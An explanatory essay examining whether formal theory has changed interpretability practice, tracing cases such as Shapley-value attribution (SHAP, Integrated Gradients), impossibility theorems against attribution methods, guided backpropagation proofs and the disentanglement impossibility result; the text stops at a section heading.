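# Has formal theory changed what interpretability researchers build?

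## How to tell whether theory changed what researchers built

Interpretability research tries to explain how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, and training then sets its millions or billions of numerical weights. Engineers therefore specify how a network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field. Interpretability researchers work backward from the finished weights.

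Most interpretability research is experimental. Researchers build a tool, run it on a network and examine the output. A smaller number of people prove theorems about the tools, or about networks and data in general. These theorems may guide the design of tools, as structural mechanics guides bridge design, or the people who build tools may not read them at all. Deciding which is true in a particular case requires some vocabulary and a rule for judging influence.

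### The tools and their vocabulary

When a language model reads the phrase "the blue door", each of its hidden units, or neurons, produces a number at each word, called its activation. One neuron might produce 6.2 at "blue" and roughly zero at the other two words, and keep to this pattern over thousands of sentences. Barez and colleagues use a similar example and add the condition that pushing the neuron's activation up or down should move the model's output toward or away from blue things. If it does, researchers say that the neuron represents the feature "blue", where a feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Many neurons respond to unrelated things, such as "blue" and closing brackets. These neurons are called polysemantic, and a popular explanation for them is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them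 overlapping directions.

"Feature" has several meanings. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use it both for a part of the network (the neuron) and for a property of the input (blueness). Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. In an older use, a feature is an input variable, such as a pixel or a column of a table.

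The older use survives in feature attribution, which scores each input variable for its contribution to one prediction. If the model continues "the blue door" with "opened", an attribution method might give "door" 0.7 and "blue" 0.1. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the activations to read off some property, such as whether the phrase mentions a colour. A successful probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers intervene. In activation patching, they replace an activation during one run with the activation from another and see whether the output changes. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rebuild the activations from a large dictionary of directions (fixed mixtures of neurons), with only a few active at once. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one feature. A circuit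 is a part of the network, including its connections, that is said to carry out a particular behaviour.

People who publish on these tools favour different ones from the people who use them. In *Position*, a paper on the state of explainability research, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) analysed 617 papers from three large machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 18% concerned feature attribution, and 31% concerned concept-based methods, which include sparse autoencoders. But of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed about a recent project, 70.6% had used feature attribution. The survey is small, but it suggests that publication and use should be considered separately, because a theorem could change the methods that designers publish without changing the ones people use.

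### Kinds of theory

An impossibility theorem is a proof that no method of a given class can do a given task under stated assumptions. A researcher who accepts the proof must give up the task or drop an assumption. Such results can have large effects. Barez and colleagues recall that in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert worked out which functions certain early neural networks could not represent, and that their results contributed to a temporary decline in neural-network research.

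An axiomatic characterisation is more inviting. The theorist lists properties that a good score ought to have and proves that only one formula has them all, and the builder can then program the formula. Exact algebra rewrites what a network already computes, with no approximation, so that its parts become easier to see. If one layer multiplies its input by a matrix *A* and the next multiplies the result by *B*, with nothing in between, then the two layers do the work of the single matrix *BA*, and a researcher may study that one matrix instead. A hardness result is about cost. It establishes that some task needs an infeasible amount of computation in the worst case, whatever the algorithm. (The brute-force version is easy to feel: a network of only 50 neurons has 2⁵⁰ subsets, about a million billion, each of them a candidate circuit.)

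Toy models are theory only in a weaker sense. A toy model is a very small network trained on synthetic data whose true features the researcher chose. If researchers can solve it or analyse it completely, they can say exactly when and why it behaves as it does. But those results cover only the toy model, whereas a theorem covers every network that meets its assumptions. Applying the toy model's results to a network with billions of weights is reasoning by analogy, which only experiments on the large network can support. Unlike most theorems, toy models let builders test a new tool on a network where the right answer is known, so they may be the easiest kind of theory to use even though they are the weakest.

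### Identifiability, with numbers

The remaining kind of result concerns identifiability, which means that only one explanation fits the available data, up to stated harmless changes such as reordering. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) define it formally in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*. Each setting θ of a statistical model's parameters gives a probability distribution *P*θ over possible observations, and the model is identifiable if *P*θ₁ = *P*θ₂ implies θ₁ = θ₂. In one of their examples, a computer simulates a coin by drawing a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ and printing "heads" if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. Both μ = 1 with σ = 2 and μ = 2 with σ = 4 give heads about 69% of the time, so no amount of output can show which pair the programmer chose.

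The case that matters most for interpretability has two hidden factors. Let *X* and *Y* be independent standard normal variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density at a point is

(1/2π) · exp(−(*x*² + *y*²)/2),

which depends only on the point's distance from the origin. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees, which gives two new variables:

*U* = (*X* + *Y*)/√2 and *V* = (*X* − *Y*)/√2.

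The point (3, 1) becomes roughly (2.83, 1.41). Its squared distance from the origin is 10 before and after, so the density is the same. *U* and *V* each have variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0. Because they are jointly normal, zero covariance makes them independent, so (*U*, *V*) has exactly the same joint distribution as (*X*, *Y*). If *X* was an object's size and *Y* its brightness, then *U* is an even blend of the two, and no amount of data can show that size and brightness, rather than the blends, were the original axes. The same holds for any angle and any number of dimensions, as Forré notes in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026).

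Normal distributions are a special case. If *X* and *Y* are instead uniform between −1 and 1, the data fill a square, and a rotation by 45 degrees turns the square into a diamond, so you can identify the axes from the corners. Independent component analysis, a classical technique for separating mixed signals, relies on such differences in shape. When the sources are independent and non-Gaussian, the data determine them up to order, sign, scale and a shift. These ambiguities are harmless, since it doesn't matter whether size comes first or second. But according to *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025), two Gaussian sources are enough to break the result, because they allow a rotation, which is a harmful ambiguity.

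Hyvärinen and colleagues stress that identifiability is a property of the model, not of any estimation method. So if a model is proven unidentifiable, researchers can't fix that with a better optimiser or a bigger dataset. They need a different kind of data or a new assumption.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, extended the idea from parameters to explanations. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every candidate circuit. Many circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly, individual circuits could be interpreted in several ways, and two different algorithms both got perfect scores on a strict intervention test. Because the network was so small, these results don't directly prove anything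 about large ones. They ask whether an explanation has to be unique, or whether predicting well and supporting control is enough.

### Communities that do not always read each other

Theory can change what researchers build only if they know about it, and interpretability developed in four groups at once. Researchers in explainable AI mostly built attribution methods and other explanations for the users of a model. Researchers in causal representation learning, which grew out of independent component analysis in statistics, prove when data determine hidden factors. The other two groups both study language models, and *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces how they became separate.

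According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, researchers in natural language processing were analysing the insides of neural networks by 2016. They had a popular workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018 and a track at the field's main conference from 2020. Mechanistic interpretability began in computer vision. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter to a model's output. In 2021 Olah's group, by then at the AI company Anthropic, turned to language models, and the movement drew in newcomers who worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and forums that the older community did not read. Saphra and Wiegreffe list four current meanings of "mechanistic": work that uncovers causal mechanisms, any work on a model's internals, work by members of the newer community,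 and interpretability in general. Both had published in the older community, which may have influenced their account of who rediscovered whose methods, but their dates are easy to check. For example, one popular guide credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, though two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

Mathematical results also spread slowly between fields. Georges Darmois and Viktor Skitovich proved the core of the identifiability result for independent components in the 1950s, but it became well known only with Pierre Comon's 1994 paper. In *Position*, a paper on causal claims in mechanistic interpretability, Lin and Liu (2026) audited first 10 and then 30 papers from that literature. None had a section setting out identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence would single out one causal explanation. Lin and Liu picked the first 10 deliberately,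 and an author can know an assumption without giving it a section. Still, the finding suggests that mechanistic interpretability researchers have not adopted a practice long standard in causal statistics.

### The test and its four outcomes

Four pieces of evidence bear on whether a theoretical result changed a practice. The most basic is a comparison of what people built before and after the result. The second is the order of dates, which can settle a case on its own. Méloux and colleagues write that existing methods score components one at a time because nobody can feasibly enumerate all the circuits in a complex model. The hardness proof they cite is from 2024, but the methods they list go back to 2020, so the proof cannot have caused the practice. Anyone who counted the possible subsets of components would have scored them one at a time anyway.

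Even if the theory came before the change, the timing could be a coincidence, so the builders' own reasons matter, preferably as stated in the papers that introduced the change. The last thing to check is whether an experiment from the same period would have produced the same change without any theorem. The turn away from saliency maps shows why this check matters. Barez and colleagues cite 2018 work showing that some attribution methods were insensitive to the parameters of the model they were supposed to explain. Such a finding is reason enough to try something else, so a theorist who claims credit for the turn has to show what the theorem added.

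Put together, the evidence can support four verdicts.

| Outcome | What the record has to show |
|---|---|
| Theory supplied the method | The builders took a formula, a training objective or an algorithm from a theoretical result |
| Theory redirected practice | The builders were already working one way, changed what they built after the result appeared, and had the result as a main reason |
| Theory explained practice afterward | The method or finding came first; the result accounts for it, and the builders carry on as before |
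| Theory left practice unchanged | The result offered or called for a change, and the builders carried on without it |

A single episode can receive more than one verdict, because a theory may give researchers a method in one year and fail to make them abandon it in another.

Even before we look at specific cases, the last two outcomes seem likely to be more common than the first two. In the literature that Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed, 77% of papers proposed a new method, roughly 20% emphasised theory and 11% gave any formal definition of what an explanation should achieve. (These figures are rough, because a language model classified the papers and matched the researchers' judgement in 88% of 25 spot checks.) Only 29.4% of their survey respondents had chosen a method for its rigorous research backing, while 52.9% cited ease of implementation or good documentation. Theorists describe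 a similar pattern. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) credits mechanistic interpretability with finding concrete phenomena that theory could then explain from first principles. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) describes a persistent gap between theories of interpretability and the design of methods, though it also proposes its own theory to close that gap.

Citations are the easiest evidence to collect, but they are weak evidence because a paper can cite work that did not influence it. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) measured how interpretability and analysis research influences the rest of language processing, using a graph of 185,384 papers and a survey of 138 people. According to the labels in the database it used, 28 of the 50 most-cited papers from outside interpretability were not strongly influenced by any interpretability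 work, even though papers in this group often cited it. The paper concluded that such papers acknowledge the findings without being driven by them. Among less-cited papers that did draw heavily on interpretability work, over a third proposed new methods. Similarly, an interpretability paper that cites a theorem in its introduction may not have been influenced by it.

Stated motives are even weaker evidence. Researchers often explain their reasons years later, in interviews or retrospectives, when they know which ideas succeeded, and a direct path from theorem to tool makes a better story than a month of trial and error. Reasons given at the time deserve more weight.

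The hardest bias to correct is in the choice of cases. People remember episodes in which a theory was visibly connected to a method, and seldom write about theorems that no builder read, so theory can look more influential than it was. Unrecorded influence has the opposite effect, because a student who reads an impossibility proof and drops a project publishes nothing about it. Famous cases can therefore show that theory has sometimes redirected practice, and how, but not how often.

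## Feature attribution axioms and the later proofs against them

Feature attribution is the clearest case in interpretability of a theory that came before the tool. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proved that a few fairness conditions leave only one way for the members of a team to divide what they earn together. In 2017 his formula became the basis of SHAP, now probably the most widely used family of attribution methods. Theorists have since proved several results against SHAP and related methods. We can therefore use this case to test both whether theory leads researchers to build methods and whether it leads them to give methods up.

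### From fairness axioms to software

In Shapley's setting, a game consists of some players and a function *v* that gives the payoff *v*(*S*) of each coalition *S*. Suppose that an empty coalition earns 0, player 1 alone earns 10, player 2 alone earns 20, and the two together earn 50. Shapley required any division of the payoff to meet four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to what the whole team earns.
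- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: a player's share of two games combined is the sum of that player's shares in each.

These axioms are enough to settle the example. You can split the game into three smaller ones. The first is worth 10 whenever player 1 takes part, the second is worth 20 whenever player 2 takes part, and the third is worth 20 only when both do. Player 2 is a dummy in the first game, so player 1 gets the full 10. Likewise, player 1 is a dummy in the second, so player 2 gets the full 20. The players are symmetric in the third, so each gets 10. By additivity, player 1 gets 20 in total and player 2 gets 30. You can split any game this way, which is why only one division satisfies the axioms.

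For *d* players the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over all coalitions *S* that leave out player *i*. The bracket is what player *i* adds to *S*. The fraction in front is the chance that exactly the members of *S* arrive before player *i* when the players turn up in random order. In the example, player 1 adds 10 when arriving first and 30 when arriving second, which averages to 20.

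To explain a prediction, researchers treat the input features as players in a game and the model's output as the payoff. *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026), a lecture hostile to SHAP, traces this idea to the early 2000s. In 2017, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee added a theorem about existing tools. Several of these, including the popular LIME (2016), explained a prediction by fitting a simple additive model, in which each feature is either present or absent and contributes a fixed amount. Lundberg and Lee listed three properties that such a model should have. The contributions should add up to the prediction (local accuracy), a missing feature should contribute nothing (missingness), and a feature's score should not fall when the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features (consistency). They proved that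 only the Shapley values have all three.

The theorem changed a specific part of the method. LIME's designers had used a rule of thumb to decide how much each altered copy of the input should count in the fit. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make the fit return Shapley values:

π(*S*) = (*d* − 1) / [C(*d*, |*S*|) × |*S*| × (*d* − |*S*|)],

where C(*d*, |*S*|) is the number of coalitions of that size. With four features, a coalition of one or three features gets a weight of 0.25 and a coalition of two gets 0.125. It is hard to see how an engineer would have guessed that pattern. Because an exact calculation needs all 2*ᵈ* coalitions, the software, called KernelSHAP, fits the model to a sample of them.

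Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan also started from axioms when they designed Integrated Gradients in 2017. The usual score at the time was the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each input. The gradient violates their axiom of sensitivity, which requires a nonzero score for a feature if an input differs from a reference input (the baseline) only in that feature and the outputs differ. For example, if a network computes min(*x*, 1), its output rises from 0 at a baseline of 0 to 1 at an input of 2, but the slope at 2 is zero. Their other main axiom, implementation invariance, requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same scores, and some earlier tools violate it.

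Integrated Gradients averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline *x*′ to the input *x*:

IGⱼ = (*x*ⱼ − *x*′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ⱼ (*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) dα.

For min(*x*, 1), the slope is 1 over half the path and 0 over the rest. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the scores always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. Other paths also have this property, but the designers chose the straight line because it treats symmetric features alike.

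In both cases, the method came from theory. The builders gave the axioms as their reason at the time, and the code used the formula derived from them. The axioms explain SHAP's popularity less well. Shapley-based explanations had existed for over a decade without becoming standard, whereas SHAP came with a free software package. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 47.1% of respondents cited popularity as a reason for picking a method, well above the share who cited rigorous backing.

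### The choice that the axioms leave open

Shapley's theorem singles out one way to divide the payoff of a given game, but applying it to a model requires defining *v*(*S*), the payoff when only the features in *S* are present. A network with ten inputs cannot run on three, so researchers usually fill in the absent features with values from a background distribution and average the outputs. The scores depend on which distribution they choose.

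Suppose a model outputs its first input and ignores its second, *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁, and the two inputs are always equal in the data, with mean 0. We want to explain the output at (1, 1). If we fill in an absent feature from its overall distribution, then *v*({1}) = 1 and *v*({2}) = 0, and the scores are 1 and 0. If we instead fill it in from its distribution given the known feature, then *v*({2}) = 1 as well, and the scores are ½ and ½, so the second feature gets half the credit even though the model ignores it. Both pairs of scores are Shapley values and satisfy all four axioms.

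Sundararajan made this objection himself in 2020, with Amir Najmi, in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. More variants have appeared since. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight of them under identical computing conditions. Some replace absent features with zeros or averages, others draw replacement values from the data, and others look for inputs on which the model would have decided differently. No variant scored best on every measure. Some people prefer variants that are "true to the model" and others prefer those that are "true to the data", and the axioms cannot settle this disagreement because every variant satisfies them.

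### Guided backpropagation and the randomised networks

The first well-known proof against an attribution method concerned guided backpropagation, a variant of the saliency map. A saliency map colours each pixel of an image by the gradient of a class score, such as the score for "tabby cat", and it tends to look like noise. Guided backpropagation gives much cleaner pictures by making a small change at the network's ReLUs, the units that replace negative numbers with zero. The true gradient calculation blocks the gradient at any ReLU that was off, and guided backpropagation also throws away every negative gradient. By 2016 and 2017 several groups had noticed that guided backpropagation draws nearly the same picture for "tabby cat" as for an unrelated class.

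*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proved why guided backpropagation rebuilds the input image whichever class the user asks about. The proof uses a three-layer image network with random weights, in which each filter responds to a small patch of the image only if the filter points at least partly in the patch's direction. Averaging many random filters that meet this condition cancels their sideways components and leaves a vector that points along the patch. Guided backpropagation computes such an average because it discards negative gradients, so every active filter counts positively. Each patch therefore contributes a copy of itself, and the copies together form the image. The plain gradient keeps its negative values, so the filters cancel and leave noise.

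Nie and colleagues estimated that about a thousand 3×3 colour filters are enough to bring the error below 0.1. They extended the result to deeper random networks and to DeconvNet, an older method that behaves similarly once the network includes max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. The theorem does not directly cover trained networks, because their weights are not random, so for those they relied on a looser argument and on experiments.

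Their paper appeared in May 2018. That October, Julius Adebayo and colleagues posted *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which reached a similar conclusion by experiment. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downward, and redrew the maps. A map that explains what the network has learned should degrade as those weights are replaced. The plain gradient maps did change, but those from guided backpropagation stayed much the same while the upper layers were randomized. They also compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on shuffled ones.

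The theorem came first by about five months, but the experiment probably had more effect on practice. Anyone can run the experiment on any attribution method, including ones invented later, whereas the proof covers a few named methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the sanity checks as an example of an influential critique and list randomisation among the field's tests of faithfulness. Of their respondents, 38.2% had used sanity checks of some kind. Nie and colleagues explained the mechanism behind what experimenters had already seen.

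### Why a complete score can mislead

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) targets SHAP and Integrated Gradients directly. Its co-authors include Been Kim, who had also worked on the sanity checks. They asked whether a user can learn from attribution scores what would happen if a feature changed. For example, a rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a higher credit score would help, or a hospital may want to know whether its model reacts to a watermark on an X-ray. As an example of this use, the paper cites a 2021 *Nature* study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, which took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on patients' survival.

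The problem appears even in a model with one input. Suppose the model is *f*(*x*) = *x*(0.8 − *x*), the baseline is 0, and the output to be explained is at *x* = 0.8. The output is 0 at both points, and the scores must add up to the difference in output, so the only feature scores 0. But the slope at 0.8 is −0.8. Raising the input to 0.9 lowers the output to −0.09, and cutting it to 0.7 raises the output to 0.07, so a user who reads the zero score as "no effect" is wrong. With *f*(*x*) = *x*(1 − *x*) instead, the score at 0.8 is +0.16 and the slope is −0.6, so a user who raises the feature because its score is positive lowers the output.

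The general theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to *f*(*x*) minus the average output over the baseline distribution. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, and their promoters have often presented such guarantees as a reason to trust them.

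Bilodeau and colleagues then treated the user as a statistician running a hypothesis test. Fix an input, a feature and a small neighbourhood around that feature's value. The user wants to tell two behaviours apart, for example whether the output rises or falls with the feature inside the neighbourhood. The user sees only the attribution scores but may apply any decision rule to them, including a random one. Specificity is the probability that the rule correctly accepts the starting hypothesis ("it rises") when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that it correctly rejects it when the alternative is true. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the description. The theorem is that

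specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

No rule that uses only the scores can guarantee better results than guessing. For any such rule, the worst-case success rates on falling and rising models add up to at most 100%, and flipping a coin already reaches that limit, with 50% for each. A rule that catches at least 90% of falling models in the worst case is therefore right about at most 10% of rising models in the worst case.

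The proof assumes that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood, which holds if even one training example lies there. It also assumes that the class of models includes functions that behave however the user likes inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this second assumption.

Given these assumptions, the argument is short. Let the baseline be uniform between −1 and 1, the input 0.1, and the neighbourhood everything within 0.2 of it. Take a model that is exactly 0 throughout the neighbourhood, so the feature has no local effect at all. The neighbourhood holds a fifth of the baseline's weight. If the model averages −1.25 over the other four fifths, its overall average is −1, and completeness forces a score of 0 − (−1) = 1. If it averages 0 there, the score is 0. By bending the function far from the input, you can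 produce any score without touching the behaviour that the user asked about. You can equally give a rising model and a falling model the same score. With many features, let the model depend on one of them alone, and linearity reduces the problem to this case. (A similar freedom to change a model without changing what an observer sees drives the impossibility theorem for disentangled representations.)

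The plain gradient does better at one version of the task than SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which were supposed to improve on it. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for a small enough neighbourhood, a gradient-based test can perfectly distinguish sensitive models from insensitive ones, while the theorem still applies to complete and linear methods. The gradient depends only on how the model behaves immediately around the input, so the model's behaviour far away doesn't affect it.

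Their remedy is to query the model. If you want to know whether the output changes when a feature moves, move the feature and look. Suppose that the model's slope never exceeds *L* and that you want to detect an output change of ε within a distance δ. They showed that *n* random evaluations can give a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of

1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))*ⁿ*.

With *L* = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five evaluations of a single feature give about 92%. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that move together, so a watermark of ten pixels takes roughly 20,000. Researchers had been building methods that perturb the input since at least 2017, so their later popularity wouldn't show that the theorem influenced anyone. Before the theorem, though, nobody had a guarantee for when such methods work.

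### Whether the worst case matters

An obvious objection is that deployed models are not the worst case. The functions in the proof are simple, but training does not select functions for making attribution methods fail, and networks trained on real data may mostly have informative attribution scores. Bilodeau and colleagues concede that their theory does not rule this out.

They offered two pieces of evidence that the problem is common. One is an average-case result. For models of the form *axⁿ* − *x*, with *a* drawn at random from a normal distribution, the sign of a complete and linear score at *x* = 1 disagrees with the sign of the slope more than a quarter of the time, given a suitable baseline. These models are too simple for the main theorem to apply, so the problem can arise even without a rich model class.

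The other is a set of experiments on eight standard datasets. Five were tables, used for tasks such as predicting credit approval or the age of a shellfish, and three were collections of small images. For each dataset, the researchers trained ten networks and computed scores for 20 test examples. They then moved each feature by up to 10% of its range to see how the model's output actually changed. In almost every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing, both at telling which direction of change would raise the output and at spotting features to which the model was insensitive.

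These results are bad for SHAP, but they don't all support the theorem's explanation. On tabular data, gradients and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing, as the theory would suggest. On images, every method did about equally badly, including the plain gradient, so completeness cannot be the whole explanation there. The experiments also tested only neural networks, while much of SHAP's use on tabular data involves ensembles of decision trees.

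A better defence is that the tests measure something SHAP was not built to compute. Shapley values divide the gap between a given prediction and the average prediction among the features. A bank that wants that division gets it, and none of the theorems here disproves this. How much the proofs matter in practice therefore depends on how many users want the division and how many want to know what would happen if a feature changed. The cancer-trial study suggests that some users confuse the two, but nobody seems to have counted how many.

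### Two proposals to repair SHAP

Marques-Silva, who works on automated reasoning, has argued for several years that SHAP's scores are wrong even by SHAP's own standards. In one example from his lecture, a model has two inputs that are each 0 or 1. If *x*₁ = 1, the model outputs 1 whatever *x*₂ is. If *x*₁ = 0, it outputs 2 when *x*₂ = 1 and −2 when *x*₂ = 0. For the input (1, 1), knowing that *x*₁ = 1 fixes the output, so *x*₂ looks irrelevant. If all inputs are equally likely, the average outputs with different features fixed are *v*(∅) = 0.5, *v*({1}) = 1, *v*({2}) = 1.5 and *v*({1, 2}) = 1. The score of *x*₁ is then ½(0.5) + ½(−0.5) = 0 and the score of *x*₂ is ½(1) + ½(0) = 0.5, so the feature that looks irrelevant gets all the credit.

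He attributes the problem to the choice of game and keeps Shapley's formula. In his version, *v*(*S*) is 1 if fixing the features in *S* guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. The scores in the example then become 1 for *x*₁ and 0 for *x*₂.

Marques-Silva and his collaborators checked all 65,536 functions of four yes-or-no features to see how common the problem is. In 99.67% of them, SHAP's exact formula gives an irrelevant feature a nonzero score for at least one input. Worse errors are rarer. An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at least one input in 61.72% of the functions, and it gets the largest score in only 1.90%. "Irrelevant" here means, in a strict logical sense, that the feature belongs to no minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. Someone who cares about average outputs could reasonably say that *x*₂ matters in the example, because it has a large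 effect whenever *x*₁ = 0. Marques-Silva's objection is strongest for users who want to know what a particular prediction was based on.

The replacement is a tool called nuSHAP. An earlier compromise reused SHAP's code with a different payoff, but it fixed the errors only for models with more than two possible outputs. *The Explanation Game* (2025) compared nuSHAP with SHAP on 50 instances from each of several tables and found essentially no correlation between their feature rankings. A company that switched would therefore have to replace nearly every explanation it had given. Computation is also an obstacle, because no known algorithm computes the corrected scores in polynomial time, according to *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026). nuSHAP can avoid part of this difficulty by checking guarantees against a sample of inputs instead of all possible ones.

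In May 2026 three independent researchers proved a different kind of limit. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, showed that when features are correlated, a ranking of them by overall importance cannot always be faithful, stable and complete. A ranking is faithful if it agrees with the scores of the model it describes, stable if it stays the same when the model is retrained, and complete if it decides every pair of features. ("Complete" here does not mean that scores add up.) Suppose that income and debt ratio are strongly correlated, and that the random seed used in training determines which of them a model relies on more. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say income. If the ranking is also stable, it puts income first even for the models that rely more on debt ratio, so it is unfaithful to those models.

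The proof takes four lines, and Caraker and colleagues verified it in the proof checker Lean, along with about 300 supporting results. Doing so exposed two inconsistencies in their original assumptions that informal review had missed. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed unstable rankings. Their numerical predictions hold up less well than the theorem. Lean can confirm that a formula follows from its assumptions, but only measurement can show whether real models satisfy them. For gradient-boosted trees with a correlation of 0.9 between two features, the basic formula predicts that the model will use the favoured feature 5.26 times as much as the other, but they measured ratios between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees.

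Their remedy is much easier to adopt than nuSHAP. The user trains 25 or more copies of the model with different seeds, averages the SHAP scores, and reports a tie when two features can't be separated. This adds a few lines of code to the existing SHAP software, but 25 training runs would be prohibitively expensive for a large network.

### SHAP in use, 2025 and 2026

The proofs seem not to have redirected practice, since there is little sign of people leaving SHAP or even asking for something with better guarantees. In 2026, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues described Shapley values as the de facto standard for feature attribution. Moshkovitz and colleagues found more variety, with 24 mentions of attribution methods spread over 16 techniques. Of their respondents, 23.5% either had not checked whether their explanations were faithful or had assumed that they were.

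In *From Questions to Insights*, Roy, Mondal and colleagues (2025) read 663 Stack Overflow questions, nearly all about SHAP and LIME, and sorted the problems users reported into seven kinds. Six are matters of engineering, such as installation, plotting and getting the explainer to accept a given type of model. The seventh is disagreement, where two explainers give different answers about the same model. The 52 practitioners they surveyed rated disagreement the most severe problem. One would expect disagreement when many scoring rules satisfy the same axioms, so these users may have met the problem that the theorists study without knowing the theorems. The survey also offered twelve possible improvements, from better tutorials to simpler set-up, but none was a guarantee of correctness.

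Satisfaction with explanation methods is mixed. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people who work on explaining language systems, and 73% reported low satisfaction with their current methods. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, by contrast, 76.5% had found explanations moderately or significantly helpful. Both samples are small. Neither study measured the use of SHAP before and after 2022, so neither can rule out that the proofs discouraged some people from using it.

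The most telling evidence comes from people who build these systems. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* was written mostly by employees of Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection. They had 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, complete 3,735 case reviews with explanations from each of the eight Shapley variants or with none. No variant reliably made the reviewers more accurate, but three raised the odds that a reviewer would report greater confidence by about half. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that such explanations may encourage people to trust the model too much, but they advise choosing among the Shapley variants more carefully and testing them on users. Their 60 references include the 2020 paper on the many Shapley values but not Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem or any of Marques-Silva's work.

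## The impossibility theorem for disentangled representations

The proofs against SHAP have done little to change how people use it, but an impossibility theorem about disentangled representations had a more visible effect. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, which circulated from 2018, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved that a popular family of methods could not work without extra assumptions. Within two years, several groups were training their networks on different kinds of data. But the core of the theorem was already 19 years old, and the same paper reported a very large experiment, so identifying what the theorem itself changed takes some care.

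### One coordinate per factor

Attribution methods explain a network after training, whereas researchers who work on disentanglement try to train networks that are easier to understand. A photograph of a face depends on a few underlying factors, such as pose, lighting and hair colour. Suppose a network compresses each photograph into a code of ten numbers. The code is disentangled if each factor has its own number in the code, so that turning the head changes only one of the ten. Researchers hoped such codes would be interpretable and would let other systems learn from fewer labelled examples. They also wanted to learn the codes from images alone, without labels for pose or lighting.

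From 2017, the popular methods were versions of the variational autoencoder (VAE). In a VAE, an encoder network turns an image *x* into a normal distribution for each coordinate of the code *z*, and a decoder network rebuilds the image from numbers drawn from those distributions. The β-VAE, which Irina Higgins and colleagues proposed in 2017, maximises

E[log *p*(*x*|*z*)] − β · KL(*q*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*z*)),

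averaged over the training images. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second penalises the gap between the encoder's distributions, *q*(*z*|*x*), and a fixed prior *p*(*z*) whose coordinates are independent standard normals. With β = 1 this is the ordinary VAE, and a larger β pushes the coordinates harder towards independence.

A larger β also makes the code carry less information about the image, so some later variants penalised only the dependence between coordinates. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE (both 2018) penalise total correlation, a measure of this dependence. Two versions of DIP-VAE push the covariances between coordinates towards zero. AnnealedVAE loosens the limit on information gradually, so that the encoder can learn one factor at a time. The idea behind these methods was that if the true factors are independent, a code with independent coordinates should recover them.

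### How two sets of factors can produce the same images

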